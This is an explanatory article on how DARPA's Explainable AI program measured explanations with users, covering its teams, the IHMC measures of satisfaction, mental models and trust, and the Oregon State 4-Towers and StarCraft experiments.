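# User Evaluations in DARPA's Explainable AI Program and Their Results

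## What was DARPA's Explainable AI program?

The Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) program was a research program of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). From May 2017 until 2021, DARPA paid eleven teams from universities and companies to build AI systems that explain themselves, and required the teams to test the explanations on people. An explanation here is information a system gives a user about why it made a decision or how it generally behaves. About 12,700 people took part in the experiments, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective by the program's two successive managers, the head of its evaluation team, and a contractor.

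DARPA is a research and development agency within the Department of Defense, created in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite. It funds research up to a proof of concept and leaves others to turn the results into products. DARPA calls the groups that do the research under contract "performers", hence the term "performer team". For XAI, it expected to pay each team between $800,000 and $2 million a year. The team at Oregon State University received $7.1 million over four years.

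### The worry about opaque models

DARPA began planning the program in 2015, three years after deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition. Deep learning trains neural networks, which are layers of simple computing units, by adjusting the strength of their connections until the outputs fit the training examples. The trained network may sort pictures very well, but its connection strengths are just numbers, and nobody can tell from them why it sorted a picture as it did.

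DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that opened the competition that August, describes how early AI systems drew logical inferences from more or less readable symbols. A developer could print the chain of inferences and build an explanation from it. But those systems cost too much to build and broke down on real-world problems. Machine learning replaced them because it worked better, but it didn't provide a readable chain of steps.

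Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, described the military side of the problem at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, in May 2016. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A New Wave of Artificial Intelligence* reported her saying that the best systems could analyze images better than people, but that their errors were "wrong in ways that no human would ever be wrong". GCN (2016), a trade publication on government technology, reported her example of a machine that identified a baby holding a toothbrush as a baby with a baseball bat. Someone who checks a human colleague's work has a fair idea of where the mistakes will be, but that experience is little help with errors of this kind.

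### Whom the program was for

David Gunning, who managed the program until 2019, traced its origin to a complaint from an intelligence analyst. He told the Institute for the Future that she had to put her name on recommendations from software that sifted large data sets, but didn't understand their rationale well enough to be comfortable doing so. Gunning said in TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019) that she would be blamed if a recommendation turned out to be wrong.

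So the program aimed at end users: people like this analyst, or the operator of a drone, who depend on an AI system's output and did not build the system. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) described the user as an expert in the subject at hand but not in machine learning. Engineers were already getting new tools for inspecting their own networks, and Gunning told TechTalks he was glad the program had not concentrated on those. (The early experiments nonetheless relied mostly on paid online workers and college students, with tasks that needed little expertise.)

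DARPA also told bidders that an explanation had only to give an understandable rationale for the machine's decision, and did not have to persuade the user that the explanation itself was correct. An explanation could therefore meet this requirement and still be wrong or unhelpful for the user's work.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a slide presentation for prospective bidders, Gunning (2016) listed questions a user would want to ask the system. The first was "Why did you do that?", and the next ones covered when the system succeeds, when it fails and when to trust it. Gunning treated the last question, how to correct an error, as extra credit. An explanation of one decision, which Gunning called a local explanation, may answer the first question. To know when a system will fail, the user needs a global explanation of its overall logic, or enough local explanations to work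 out that logic.

### Two problem areas

DARPA asked for work on data analytics, autonomy, or both. In the data analytics problem, an AI searches large amounts of images, video and other data for items of interest, and an analyst decides which of them deserve attention. In the slides' example, the system reports two trucks performing a loading activity and explains why it picked that item. The analyst then passes it on, investigates further or dismisses it as a false alarm.

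Several teams worked on a simpler, related problem called visual question answering (VQA), in which an AI answers questions about an image. For example, if shown a photograph of a tennis match and asked which sport the people are playing, the AI should answer "tennis". VQA suits experiments because anyone can judge the answers without training in intelligence work.

In the autonomy problem, an operator sends a drone on simulated missions. The drone's software explains its behavior after each flight, and the operator decides which future tasks to delegate to it. The AI is typically a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. One team's agent had learned to look for lost hikers in a simulated national park. DARPA was more interested in explanations of decisions that matter to a mission, such as where to search next, than in explanations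 of low-level motor control. This half of the program was aimed at future systems. Gunning said in 2019 that autonomous systems trained through deep learning were not quite in the field yet.

The whole program was unclassified. DARPA did not require the first round of test problems to relate to defense, and most did not. Teams explained AI systems that played Atari games or recognized what people were doing in cooking videos.

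### Three technical strategies

The call for proposals outlined three ways to obtain explanations from a machine-learning system and allowed bidders to combine them or propose something else.

Deep explanation modifies deep learning so that a network learns features people can name, or adds a second network that learns to explain the first one's decisions in words. Such a system might label a bird a downy woodpecker and cite its black and white plumage and the red spot on its crown. A weakness of the two-network version is that its design doesn't guarantee that the second network's explanation matches what caused the first network's decision.

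Interpretable models are alternatives to standard deep networks. They have a structure that a person can follow, such as a short list of if-then rules or a model of causes and effects.

Model induction treats the original system as a black box, without changing it. "You experiment with it and try to infer its behavior," Gunning told Scientific American. The result is a simpler model that approximates the original and that people can understand.

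RISE, a method that Boston University researchers developed under the program, also works without access to the AI's internals. It varies the input image, records how the AI's output changes, and uses the results to produce a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the AI's decision. If the AI identifies a cat in a photograph, the map might highlight the ears and whiskers. It might also highlight the sofa, which would suggest that the background influenced the decision.

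A saliency map shows where the influential parts of the input were. It does not show what the system stood to gain from one choice over another, and with a reinforcement learning agent that is often what the user wants to know. Reward bars address this. They are a chart of the separate kinds of future reward an agent expects from each possible action. Write *Q(s, a)* for the total future reward that the agent expects from action *a* in situation *s*. If the reward comes in *k* kinds, the total is a sum:

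*Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₖ(s, a)*

The chart has one bar for each term. Suppose an agent in a war game can attack a fort or a tower. For the fort, it expects 60 points from damage to the enemy and −20 from its own losses, for a total of 40. For the tower, it expects 30 and −5, for a total of 25. It attacks the fort, and the user can see from the bars, but not from the totals alone, that it accepts heavier losses for a larger gain.

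### The teams

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) described the eleven performer teams partway through the work. Aha led the program's evaluation at the time. Three teams worked on both problem areas, three only on autonomy, and five only on data analytics. Most teams had partners at other institutions. The table lists the teams in that order, with each team's lead organization and some of its first-phase test problems.

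| Team | Type of explanation | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Explanations that come straight from the model, and others chosen to fit the user's beliefs | Driving, StarCraft II, VQA |
| Charles River Analytics | Narratives drawn from a causal model of the AI | Atari and StarCraft II, detecting pedestrians |
| UCLA | Explanations at three levels: the parts of a scene, causes, and the value of outcomes | Household robot in virtual reality, scenes from a camera network |
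| Oregon State | Visual and written explanations for people who test an agent before its use | Real-time strategy games |
| PARC | Interactive displays of a drone's situation, actions and policy | Simulated drone flights |
| Carnegie Mellon | Interactive explanations of reinforcement learning agents | Standard learning simulations, service robots, the electrical grid |
| SRI International | "Show-and-tell": visual evidence with a written justification | VQA, questions about films |
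| Raytheon BBN | Statements, highlighted images, similar cases, and reasons against other answers | VQA |
| UT Dallas | Decision diagrams that users can explore and correct | Activities in cooking and laboratory videos |
| Texas A&M | Heat maps and topic clusters that show which features drove a prediction | Social media posts and news |
| Rutgers | Examples from the training data, selected to teach the user how the model decides | Images, text, VQA |

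The types of explanation in the middle column have little in common. Rutgers's system shows users a few well-chosen pictures, while PARC's takes them through a flight on a map. A study's finding that "explanations" helped or failed to help therefore applies to one of these displays with one kind of task. DARPA had planned to test the teams' systems on common problems in the second phase, which would have allowed direct comparison, but chose a wider range of problems instead.

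A twelfth team, made up of psychologists led by the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida, reviewed work on explanation in philosophy and psychology instead of building AI, and advised the other teams on how to measure the effects of explanations. DARPA had also asked for a computational model that could predict how well an explanation would work. This "proved to be a bridge too far", Gunning and colleagues wrote in the retrospective, though the team did produce descriptive models of the process. The Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) was the government's evaluator.

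### Two starting assumptions

The program began from the belief, stated in its call for proposals, that there was an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. According to the call, the most accurate techniques, such as deep learning, were often the least explainable, while the most explainable, such as decision trees (which reach an answer through a series of simple branching questions), were less accurate. Gunning's slides for bidders showed this in a chart, with deep learning high on accuracy and low on explainability and decision trees the reverse. The slides marked the explainability scale as "notional", and the chart illustrated what researchers generally thought rather than plotting measurements. DARPA funded a portfolio of techniques so that future developers could choose from anywhere along this range.

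By 2021 the program's leaders had partly moved away from this view. Gunning and colleagues reported evidence from the program that explainability can improve performance. They suggested that training a system to produce explanations as well as answers provides an additional training signal, which helps the system learn better internal representations of the world. They added that this may not hold in every case, and that much work remained to establish when it does.

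This weakens the original claim but doesn't quite overturn it. The mechanism improves a single model by also training it to explain, whereas the 2016 chart compared different families of models. A deep network that gains accuracy this way may still be far harder to follow than a decision tree. The improvement is also in the AI's accuracy, and people using a more accurate AI don't necessarily do better work.

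That second matter rested on the program's other assumption, a chain of effects that IHMC diagrammed. An explanation revises the user's mental model, which is the user's idea of how the AI works and when it succeeds or fails. A better mental model lets the user perform better with the system, and appropriate trust replaces the user's initial, uninformed trust or mistrust. Gunning told TechTalks that the user would stop "blindly trusting or mistrusting" the system and get a calibrated idea of how to use it.

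Any step in this chain could fail. A user might find an explanation clear but learn nothing from it about the system's weak points, or might know the weak points but lack the time to act on them. Gunning and Aha allowed that the AI's recommendations and the user's mental model might even lower the user's performance.

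## How did the program define and measure a good explanation?

The program expected an explanation to improve the user's mental model, and a better mental model to improve the user's work and trust. Any of these steps could fail, so the evaluators wanted to measure each one separately, using data from people. Gunning and Aha wrote that measuring a model's explainability automatically would be convenient, but that an explanation's effectiveness depends on how it helps a user, which takes an experiment with users to determine. Researchers who develop explainable AI often skip such experiments, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans*.

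### IHMC's model of explaining

The Naval Research Laboratory used IHMC's diagram of this chain of effects to plan the teams' experiments. According to the IHMC team's *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), the process begins when someone teaches the user to operate the AI. The user forms an initial mental model, which the AI's explanations then refine.

Suppose a drone searches a park for lost hikers. A new operator assumes it will start near where they were last seen. It flies to a distant stream instead, and the on-screen explanation is that lost hikers tend to follow water. The operator now expects the drone to favor streams. On a later mission, the operator has a report of hikers on a dry ridge, predicts that the drone will waste time in the valley, and redirects it. The explanation changed the operator's mental model, which changed both the operator's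 decision and trust in the drone for this kind of search.

Hoffman and colleagues presented these steps as hypotheses. Five years later, in a revised version of the paper, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), they conceded that the diagram was deficient as a psychological model. The diagram was meant to show where researchers should measure something. Users don't learn in fixed stages. They may notice a gap in their understanding, make up a story about how the AI works, and check whether the story is plausible, several times or not at all.

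The team also warned that an explanation can make understanding worse. If it overwhelms users with detail or gives them no chance to ask questions, they may lose curiosity and keep a flawed mental model. IHMC therefore wrote a short checklist for users to fill in whenever they ask for an explanation. Users mark their reasons for asking, such as surprise at what the AI did or a wish to know what it will do next. But curiosity did not become one of the program's official measures.

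The program's official list had five measures: explanation goodness, explanation satisfaction, the user's mental model, task performance, and appropriate trust and reliance. DARPA's first version, in the 2016 slides for bidders, had all of these except explanation goodness, which IHMC's work added later. The slides also offered extra credit for systems whose errors a user could identify and correct.

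### Goodness and satisfaction

Explanation goodness is a judge's assessment of the explanation itself, made without using the AI for a task. IHMC's checklist has seven yes-or-no statements. The first five cover whether the explanation is satisfying, detailed enough and complete enough, and whether it helps the reader understand how the tool works and how to use it. The last two cover whether it lets the reader know how accurate and how trustworthy the tool is. Hoffman and colleagues advised against using the people who built the system as judges.

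The checklist takes little effort to apply, and developers can use it as a guide while they design an explanation. But Hoffman and colleagues held that whether a statement counts as an explanation depends on what the user already knows and wants to do. For example, a computer scientist may judge a chart of expected rewards complete even though a drone operator can't read it. The checklist also has no item on whether the explanation matches what happened inside the AI, and a judge who only reads the explanation couldn't tell. So a fluent and detailed account of the wrong cause could pass all seven items.

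Explanation satisfaction is the user's own rating of an explanation after working with the system. IHMC's 2018 scale has eight statements, and users rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. The statements closely resemble those in the goodness checklist, but users answer them with a task in mind. The 2023 version has seven statements. It omits the one closest to the program's purpose, that the explanation lets the user judge when to trust the tool and when not to.

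IHMC ran two small studies to check the satisfaction scale. In the first, 35 people at a DARPA meeting of explainable-AI researchers marked nine draft statements as essential, useful or unnecessary. Many found a statement about irrelevant details confusing, and the team removed it.

In the second study, eight students and junior researchers at IHMC used the scale to rate explanations of everyday technology, such as how cruise control works and how computers predict hurricanes. Experts had written the good explanations, and the research team had written bad ones that were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. The good ones received much higher ratings on average, but with so few raters the difference was only marginally significant (*p* < 0.08, where researchers usually require 0.05). The published average for the good explanations was 42.75 points, which is above the maximum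 of 40 for eight statements worth up to 5 points each. The volunteers may have used a longer draft of the scale.

The evidence suggests that the scale can probably distinguish a careful explanation from a visibly poor one. It doesn't show that users would give a low rating to a polished explanation that is wrong, so it only partly supports Hoffman and colleagues' conclusion that the scale was valid. In *Measures for explainable AI*, the team acknowledged that people may say they are satisfied with an explanation even when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed.

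### The user's mental model

A mental model is harder to measure than an opinion, because users may not be able to put all of it into words and tend to overestimate how well they understand complex systems. DARPA's 2016 slides broke the problem down into things a user should be able to do, including understanding individual decisions and the overall system, assessing the system's strengths and weaknesses, and predicting what it will do next.

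Hoffman and colleagues listed eleven methods for eliciting a user's mental model of an AI system. The quickest is a prediction task. The researcher shows the user a new case, asks what the AI will do, and compares the answer with what the AI does. Hoffman and colleagues recommended also asking users for their confidence and their reasons, since a correct prediction can be a lucky guess.

Other methods take longer but reveal more. Users may think aloud while they work, or draw a diagram of how they think the system works. In a "glitch detector" task, they look for errors the researcher has planted in an explanation. In another task, they read an explanation, list what is right and wrong with it, and compare their list with an expert's.

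Researchers can score such answers by breaking them into simple claims. Hoffman and colleagues broke an expert's explanation of cruise control into six claims, one of which was that the control unit calculates the car's speed. A user whose account includes three of the six would score 50%. This score measures how complete the user's mental model is, but it doesn't count false beliefs, so researchers need to count those separately.

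Users can also score well on prediction tasks without understanding the AI. Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a user knows the subject well but knows nothing about the AI. The user could predict the correct answer every time and be right about the AI in 80 cases. Knowledge of the AI matters mainly in the other 20, where the user has to foresee an error, but a single overall score doesn't separate the two groups. Hoffman and colleagues suggested examining both typical and atypical cases, and noted that researchers need a clear rationale for choosing them.

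The 2023 paper questioned whether a user's ability to predict an AI's answers is a good measure of understanding. The team pointed out that a user who can always predict the answers might not need the AI. Good predictions might also come from a few rules of thumb that fail when conditions change.

For these reasons the team advised researchers to combine methods. It cited an experiment in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behavior, and another in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited and even incorrect understanding of it. Hoffman and colleagues considered it enough to use the more laborious methods with 10 to 12 representative participants. If those participants' mental models matched their performance, later studies could measure performance alone.

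### Task performance

Task performance is how well the user does the job the AI is meant to support. For example, an analyst might decide which of the AI's reports are false alarms, and the researcher would count the correct decisions and record how long they took. Researchers can also count how many practice cases a user needs to reach a set standard. Hoffman and colleagues liked this measure because it could be used to compare very different AI systems on the same scale.

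DARPA also allowed artificial tasks, which researchers introduce to diagnose the user's understanding. What a result shows therefore depends on the task. Better guesses about what a game-playing agent will do next are evidence about the user's mental model, but they don't show that anyone's work improved.

Even on a realistic task, the score measures the combined performance of the user and the AI, so it goes up if the AI becomes more accurate, whether or not the user has learned anything. A good score may also not reflect problems that matter to an organization. Hoffman and colleagues gave the example of a system that raises efficiency but leaves workers discontented.

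The team suggested that the most direct test might be whether the intended users adopt the system. Early medical AI systems failed that test because doctors wouldn't accept a diagnosis on faith, so developers added explanations. But the team also observed that many users may be content with shallow explanations, which means adoption has the same weakness as satisfaction ratings.

IHMC did not set pass marks for any of these measures. Hoffman and colleagues illustrated why with two surgeons who both succeed 90% of the time. That rate might get a surgeon who specializes in carpal tunnel surgery, a routine wrist operation, into trouble, but colleagues would consider a spinal surgeon with the same rate a miracle worker. The data can't determine what counts as good enough, so an agency that buys an AI system would have to set that threshold as a matter of policy for each use.

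### Appropriate trust and reliance

Gunning and Aha defined the fifth measure as the user's ability to know when to trust the system's recommendations and when not to. IHMC's trust scale doesn't measure this ability directly. Users rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with eight statements: they are confident in the tool, it is predictable, it is reliable, they feel safe relying on it, it is fast, they are wary of it, it can outperform a novice, and they like using it for decisions.

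The team took most of the new scale's statements from an older scale for drivers learning to use cruise control. Hoffman and colleagues argued that the new scale was reliable because it overlapped with scales other researchers had already tested, but they didn't report a test of the new combination of statements. The 2023 paper described the team's own evaluations of its measures as small and called for more validation.

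One of the statements is "I can count on it to be correct all the time." If the AI is wrong in a fifth of cases, a user who understands it well should disagree, which lowers the user's trust score. A higher score is therefore not always better. Hoffman and colleagues, who were aware of the general problem, distinguished justified from unjustified trust and mistrust, and expected every user to have a mixture of all four. A single score can't represent that mixture. Our drone operator, for example, might rightly trust the drone in open country, rightly mistrust it in forest, and be wrong about how it behaves in snow.

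Trust also changes with experience. A skeptical user may come to trust an AI for good reasons after an explanation, then see it make a mistake no human would make and stop believing any of its answers. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommended asking about trust after single cases, partway through the experiment, and at the end. The 2023 paper mentioned findings that users may need fewer than ten cases to form a reasonable mental model and begin to trust an AI. A questionnaire given only at the end of a long session would miss that period. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a July 2021 slide presentation by Matt Turek, who took over as program manager in 2019, also listed among the program's lessons that measures can change over time.

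### Why a trust rating or an agreement rate is not enough

Researchers can also observe whether users follow the AI, which is called reliance. Behavior is better evidence of reliance than a questionnaire, but only if researchers separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong.

Take an invented task with 100 cases and two possible answers to each, such as "threat" or "no threat". The AI is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20. Write *R* for the number of right AI answers that a user follows, and *W* for the number of wrong ones. With only two possible answers, a user who overrides a wrong answer always gets the case right. The user's score and rate of agreement with the AI are then:

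*score = R + (20 − W)*

*agreement = R + W*

Three groups of users might behave as follows.

| Group | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | Agreement with the AI | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 15 | 90% | 80 |
| B | 75 | 5 | 80% | 90 |
| C | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80 |

Group B scores highest and agrees with the AI least. If group A worked without explanations and group B worked with them, then the explanations reduced over-reliance from 15 cases to 5 and raised the score by 10 points, while agreement fell from 90% to 80%. A researcher who looked only at agreement might report that the explanations had damaged trust.

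Group C always follows the AI, so its score of 80 is the AI's own accuracy. Group A also scores 80, but its users override the AI ten times. Five of those overrides correct an error and the other five replace a right answer with a wrong one, so the effects cancel out.

The same agreement rate can produce very different scores. Group B scores 90 with 80% agreement, but at that rate it would score 100 if users followed all of the AI's right answers and none of its wrong ones, and 60 if they followed all 20 wrong answers and 60 of the right ones.

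A trust rating has the same problem, because it sums up a user's attitude to all 100 cases without showing which answers the user believed. If ratings matched behavior, group C would report the most trust, although its users catch none of the AI's errors. A group that had learned to catch errors might reasonably report less trust than before.

To measure appropriate reliance, a researcher needs to know the AI's answer, the correct answer, and the user's final answer in every case. It also helps to record the user's answer before they see the AI's. Otherwise, the researcher can't tell whether a user followed the AI or reached the same answer independently. The test must also include enough AI errors. If the AI is right in 98 of 100 cases, only two cases can reveal over-reliance.

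### The four experimental conditions

To show that an explanation caused an improvement, a researcher has to compare measurements from people who worked under different conditions. Gunning and Aha listed four such conditions, and the table adds an invented average score for each.

| Condition | What the user works with | Invented score |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A conventional, state-of-the-art AI that can't explain itself | 78 |
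| Without explanation | The explainable AI, with its explanations switched off | 74 |
| Partial explanation | The explainable AI, with some parts of its explanations removed | 79 |
| With explanation | The explainable AI, with an explanation of every decision | 80 |

Comparing users' scores with and without explanations isolates the effect of the explanations, since the AI is the same in both conditions. In this example, the effect is 6 points. Testing partial explanations can help show which parts of an explanation matter. If removing a written justification but keeping a saliency map lowered the score by only 1 point, the justification contributed little beyond what users got from the map.

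The score without explanations is 4 points lower than the score with the conventional AI. This drop comes from switching to an explainable model, which may be less accurate, as DARPA feared when it began the program. A study that compared the explainable AI with and without explanations would correctly report a gain of 6 points, but an organization that already has the conventional AI would care most about the gain from replacing it, which is only 2 points.

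The comparison with the conventional system can also mislead. In its call for proposals, DARPA planned to give that system a basic interface. If users did better with the explainable system, a better interface might be part of the reason. The teams therefore also had to measure their AI's accuracy without users and compare it with that of conventional models.

None of the four conditions has people do the task without AI, so comparing them can show whether explanations improve a person's work with the AI, but not whether that person would have done as well alone.

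### Three evaluations and no common test

DARPA originally imagined testing at three levels of effort. Developers would use automated checks as often as they liked. Perhaps once a month, they would get reactions from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About once a year, they would run more intensive experiments in which people performed complex tasks.

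The program had three major evaluations, one in its first phase and two in its second. The first phase began in May 2017 and lasted 18 months. Each team chose its own test problem and proposed its own way of measuring explanations. The Naval Research Laboratory, with IHMC's help, wrote a framework that the teams used as a template for their experiments. The teams ran the first evaluation in fall 2018 and presented the results at a program meeting that winter.

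DARPA planned stricter testing for the second phase, which was to last 30 months. The government's evaluator would set common problems in data analytics and autonomy, and every team would test its system on them, because DARPA didn't want each project to have a problem tailored to its own method. The evaluator would vary the problems and make them progressively harder, so that teams couldn't engineer a system for one particular test. DARPA also asked bidders to consider problems that could grow into an open international competition.

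By November 2017, DARPA had a list of candidates. For data analytics, the list included answering questions about images and films, and recognizing activities in videos. For autonomy, it included the strategy game StarCraft II, a driving simulator, and a drone simulator.

DARPA then dropped the common test. In their retrospective, Gunning and colleagues explained that it soon became clear that exploring a variety of approaches across many kinds of problems would be more valuable. This reasoning has some merit, since a display that takes a user through a drone flight has no obvious use in a test about photographs, and a common problem would have pushed the teams toward similar systems early in the field's development.

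But the decision made it impossible to rank the eleven approaches from the program's results. If one team's explanations improved performance by 10% and another's had no effect, the difference might come from the explanations, the difficulty of the tasks or the people who took part. After the program ended, the field still needed standardized metrics, as Stumpf, Teso and Daly wrote in *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a 2025 research seminar.

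The second phase was also meant to test the computational model of explanation that IHMC never managed to build. DARPA expected the model after 24 months and its software at the end of the phase, and IHMC was to check the model's predictions against the teams' results. With it, a developer could have compared many designs on a computer and tested only the most promising ones on people. IHMC's descriptive models, such as the diagram of the explanation process, help a researcher decide what to measure, but they can't predict the result.

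### Grading the studies

The eleven teams did not work on common problems and ran very different experiments, so the evaluators needed another way to assess them. For the program's final year, a group led by Eric Vorm of the Naval Research Laboratory developed the Explanation Scoring System (ESS). Despite its name, the ESS graded the design of a team's user study rather than the quality of its explanations.

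The graders assessed whether a study was technically and methodologically sound. According to Gunning and colleagues, they considered the task and its subject area, the explanations and their interface, the choice of users, the hypothesis, and the collection and analysis of the data. A careful study that found an explanation useless could therefore earn a higher grade than one that reported a large benefit but had, say, no suitable comparison group.

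A high ESS grade is thus a reason to believe a study's result, whatever the result was. *Scorecard for Self-Explaining Capabilities of AI Systems* (Klein, Hoffman and Mueller, 2021) describes another product of the program, which is easy to confuse with the ESS. This scorecard rates AI systems by the kinds of support they give users who are trying to understand them.

Gunning and colleagues concluded from the evaluations that researchers will often need several types of measures to judge an explainable system, and that the most effective teams combined computer scientists with specialists in fields such as experimental psychology or human-computer interaction. Some teams adopted IHMC's measures in the program's later years, but the teams never all used the same set of questions, which makes their results harder to combine.

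Every experiment also went through two ethics reviews, as Defense Department policy requires for research on people. An institutional review board, a local committee that protects research participants, reviewed the plan first. A Defense Department human subjects protection office then reviewed the plan and the board's findings.

Of the roughly 12,700 participants, about 1,900 were supervised, meaning that a member of the research team guided them through the experiment in person or over a video call. The other 10,800 or so, about 85% of the total, followed the instructions on their own, for example on Mechanical Turk. Unsupervised studies can collect ratings and predictions from many people inexpensively, while supervised ones allow a researcher to ask follow-up questions or notice that a participant has misunderstood the task. The total covers many separate experiments with different AI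 systems, so readers can't infer from it how many people any single finding is based on.

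## Did explanations help people predict what the AI would do?

Several teams ran experiments that mainly measured users' mental models of the AI. Most asked people to predict what the AI would do, and some also asked them to describe how it worked.

The timing of the explanation affects what the results mean. In the experiments with game-playing agents and drones, the explanation usually came after the decision, so it could help people predict only if they learned something from it that applied to later decisions. In the experiments with images, people usually saw an explanation of a case before predicting the AI's answer to that same case. This is an easier test, because the explanation can contain clues to the answer.

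### The 4-Towers experiment

Oregon State University's team compared saliency maps with reward bars in an experiment with 124 people from the university, described in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019). None of them majored in computer science or had taken an AI course, but 97 had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours.

The team built a simple game called 4-Towers for the experiment. An agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants and must attack one quadrant each turn. It earns points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points for damage to itself or its allies. Everyone watching had to consider the same decisions. In earlier studies, people who watched commercial games such as StarCraft II, which have vastly more possible actions, had noticed different decisions from one another.

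The experiment had four conditions, with about 30 people in each. Everyone saw the map, the agent's action and the score. One group also saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both, and one saw neither. To make the saliency maps, the researchers changed one property of an object at a time, such as whether it was a friend or an enemy, and measured how much the agent's expected reward changed. A bigger change made the object brighter on the map. The reward bars showed six kinds of expected reward, such as the points for destroying an enemy fort.

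Over a two-hour session, participants followed the agent through 14 decisions. Before each one, they predicted what it would attack and gave a reason. They then saw the attack and whatever explanation their group received. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made its decisions. The researchers gave each description 25% for each of four basic ideas it included, added a little for further insights, and deducted a little for errors.

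People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (*p* = 0.005). Neither kind of explanation alone produced a significant gain over no explanation. But when Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars scored higher than people who hadn't (*p* = 0.012), and saliency maps showed a weaker difference in the same direction (*p* = 0.086). Perhaps each kind helps a little, and only their combined effect was large enough to detect in groups of 30.

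The two kinds of explanation also seemed to draw attention to different things. The researchers looked for 18 ideas and errors in the descriptions and picked out four that differed between the groups.

| What participants noticed about the agent | How many mentioned it | How many of those had seen the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It tries to maximize its score | 46 | 36 had seen reward bars |
| It takes future points into account | 13 | 9 had seen reward bars |
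| It expects penalties that it shouldn't | 8 | 8 had seen reward bars |
| It behaves differently when it is about to die | 15 | 10 had seen saliency maps |

About half of all participants saw each kind of explanation, so if explanations made no difference, about half of the people in each row would still have seen that row's kind. The second and fourth rows are close to that. The first and third are more convincing evidence of an effect, though the researchers chose these four rows because they stood out.

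The third row describes a real flaw in the agent. During training, it sometimes made random moves to explore, and some of them hit its own side. Its estimates came to include the penalties for these accidents, and still included them after training, when the random moves had stopped. The agent never attacked a friend if it had another option, so nobody could have spotted the flaw from its behavior alone. The reward bars made it visible, and eight people with no training in AI found it.

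### Better descriptions, but not better predictions

How well people predicted the agent's next move depended mostly on the situation. A random guess would be right 25% of the time. At four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so explanations could add little. At two others, no group did better than guessing. In both cases the agent faced several similar enemies and attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest. At one of these two decisions, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong. The weight the agent gave its own health determined its choice there, and Anderson and colleagues suggested that people needed the saliency maps to see how large that weight was.

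At another decision, 77% of participants predicted the agent's action incorrectly. Many expected it to attack a weak tank or one that threatened a friend, but it attacked an enemy elsewhere. About two thirds of those who were right had seen reward bars, and one of them reasoned that destroying a fort was worth more points than destroying a tank.

At three decisions, participants with no explanations were best at predicting what the agent would do, and those with both kinds were worst. In one of these decisions, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. A participant without explanations predicted this because that enemy had the lowest health. Participants with both kinds tried to account for everything they had seen, such as the agent's own health and whether each object was a friend, and rejected the simple answer.

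People who saw both explanations also needed more extra time at every decision than the saliency group and the reward group put together. They ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer report on the experiment, found that the combined explanation imposed a disproportionately high mental workload, as measured by a NASA questionnaire.

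The researchers found no evidence that any group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions. The decisions varied so much in difficulty that the researchers could have missed a small improvement, but there was clearly no large one.

People can get better at describing an agent without getting better at predicting it, because a description can be right about the agent's goals but leave out how much each one matters. A user who has learned that the agent tries to destroy forts and avoid damage to itself would get a good score for describing it. But if the agent can attack either a strong fort or a weak tank on a new map, the user has to estimate several rewards and add them up to predict its choice. The agent's neural networks do this in an instant, while the user might still have to guess.

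### Agents with a model of the future

The team also suggested that the predictions were poor because the 4-Towers agent was "model-free", meaning it had learned how much reward to expect from each action but not what would happen next. People may struggle to form a coherent model of an agent that doesn't have one itself.

To test this, the team built a second game inside StarCraft II, in which two AI players buy units and send them into battle in 30-second waves. The new agent was "model-based", meaning that it had learned to predict the next state of the game and chose its purchases by looking several moves ahead. Its explanation was a tree of possible futures, which showed users the actions the agent had considered, the opponent's likely responses, and the game states it predicted would follow.

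In *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues summarized a comparison with 22 students who had played strategy games but had no AI expertise. Eleven saw the full tree. The other eleven used the same interface with a model-free agent, whose "tree" went only one step deep. The researchers counted how many remarks about the agent's reasoning drew on the explanation.

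| Type of remark | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Reads something off the explanation | 7 | 23 |
| Draws a conclusion about how the agent thinks | 9 | 16 |
| Reports a flaw, or finds the explanation confusing | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 48 |

Ten of the eleven people in the model-based group made at least one such remark, compared with five of the eleven in the other group, so the difference didn't come from one or two talkative participants.

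This is evidence that people used the richer explanation, but weaker evidence that they understood the agent better. A tree with many branches gives people more to talk about than a tree with one level. The largest difference was in the first row, where people only read something off the screen. Remarks also counted whether or not they were correct, and the last category mixes people who found a flaw with people who were confused. Dodge and colleagues called the results encouraging and used model-based agents from then on. They also noticed that participants had to work out for themselves how to examine an agent, so they developed a step-by-step procedure called After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI).

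### The agent that had memorized its moves

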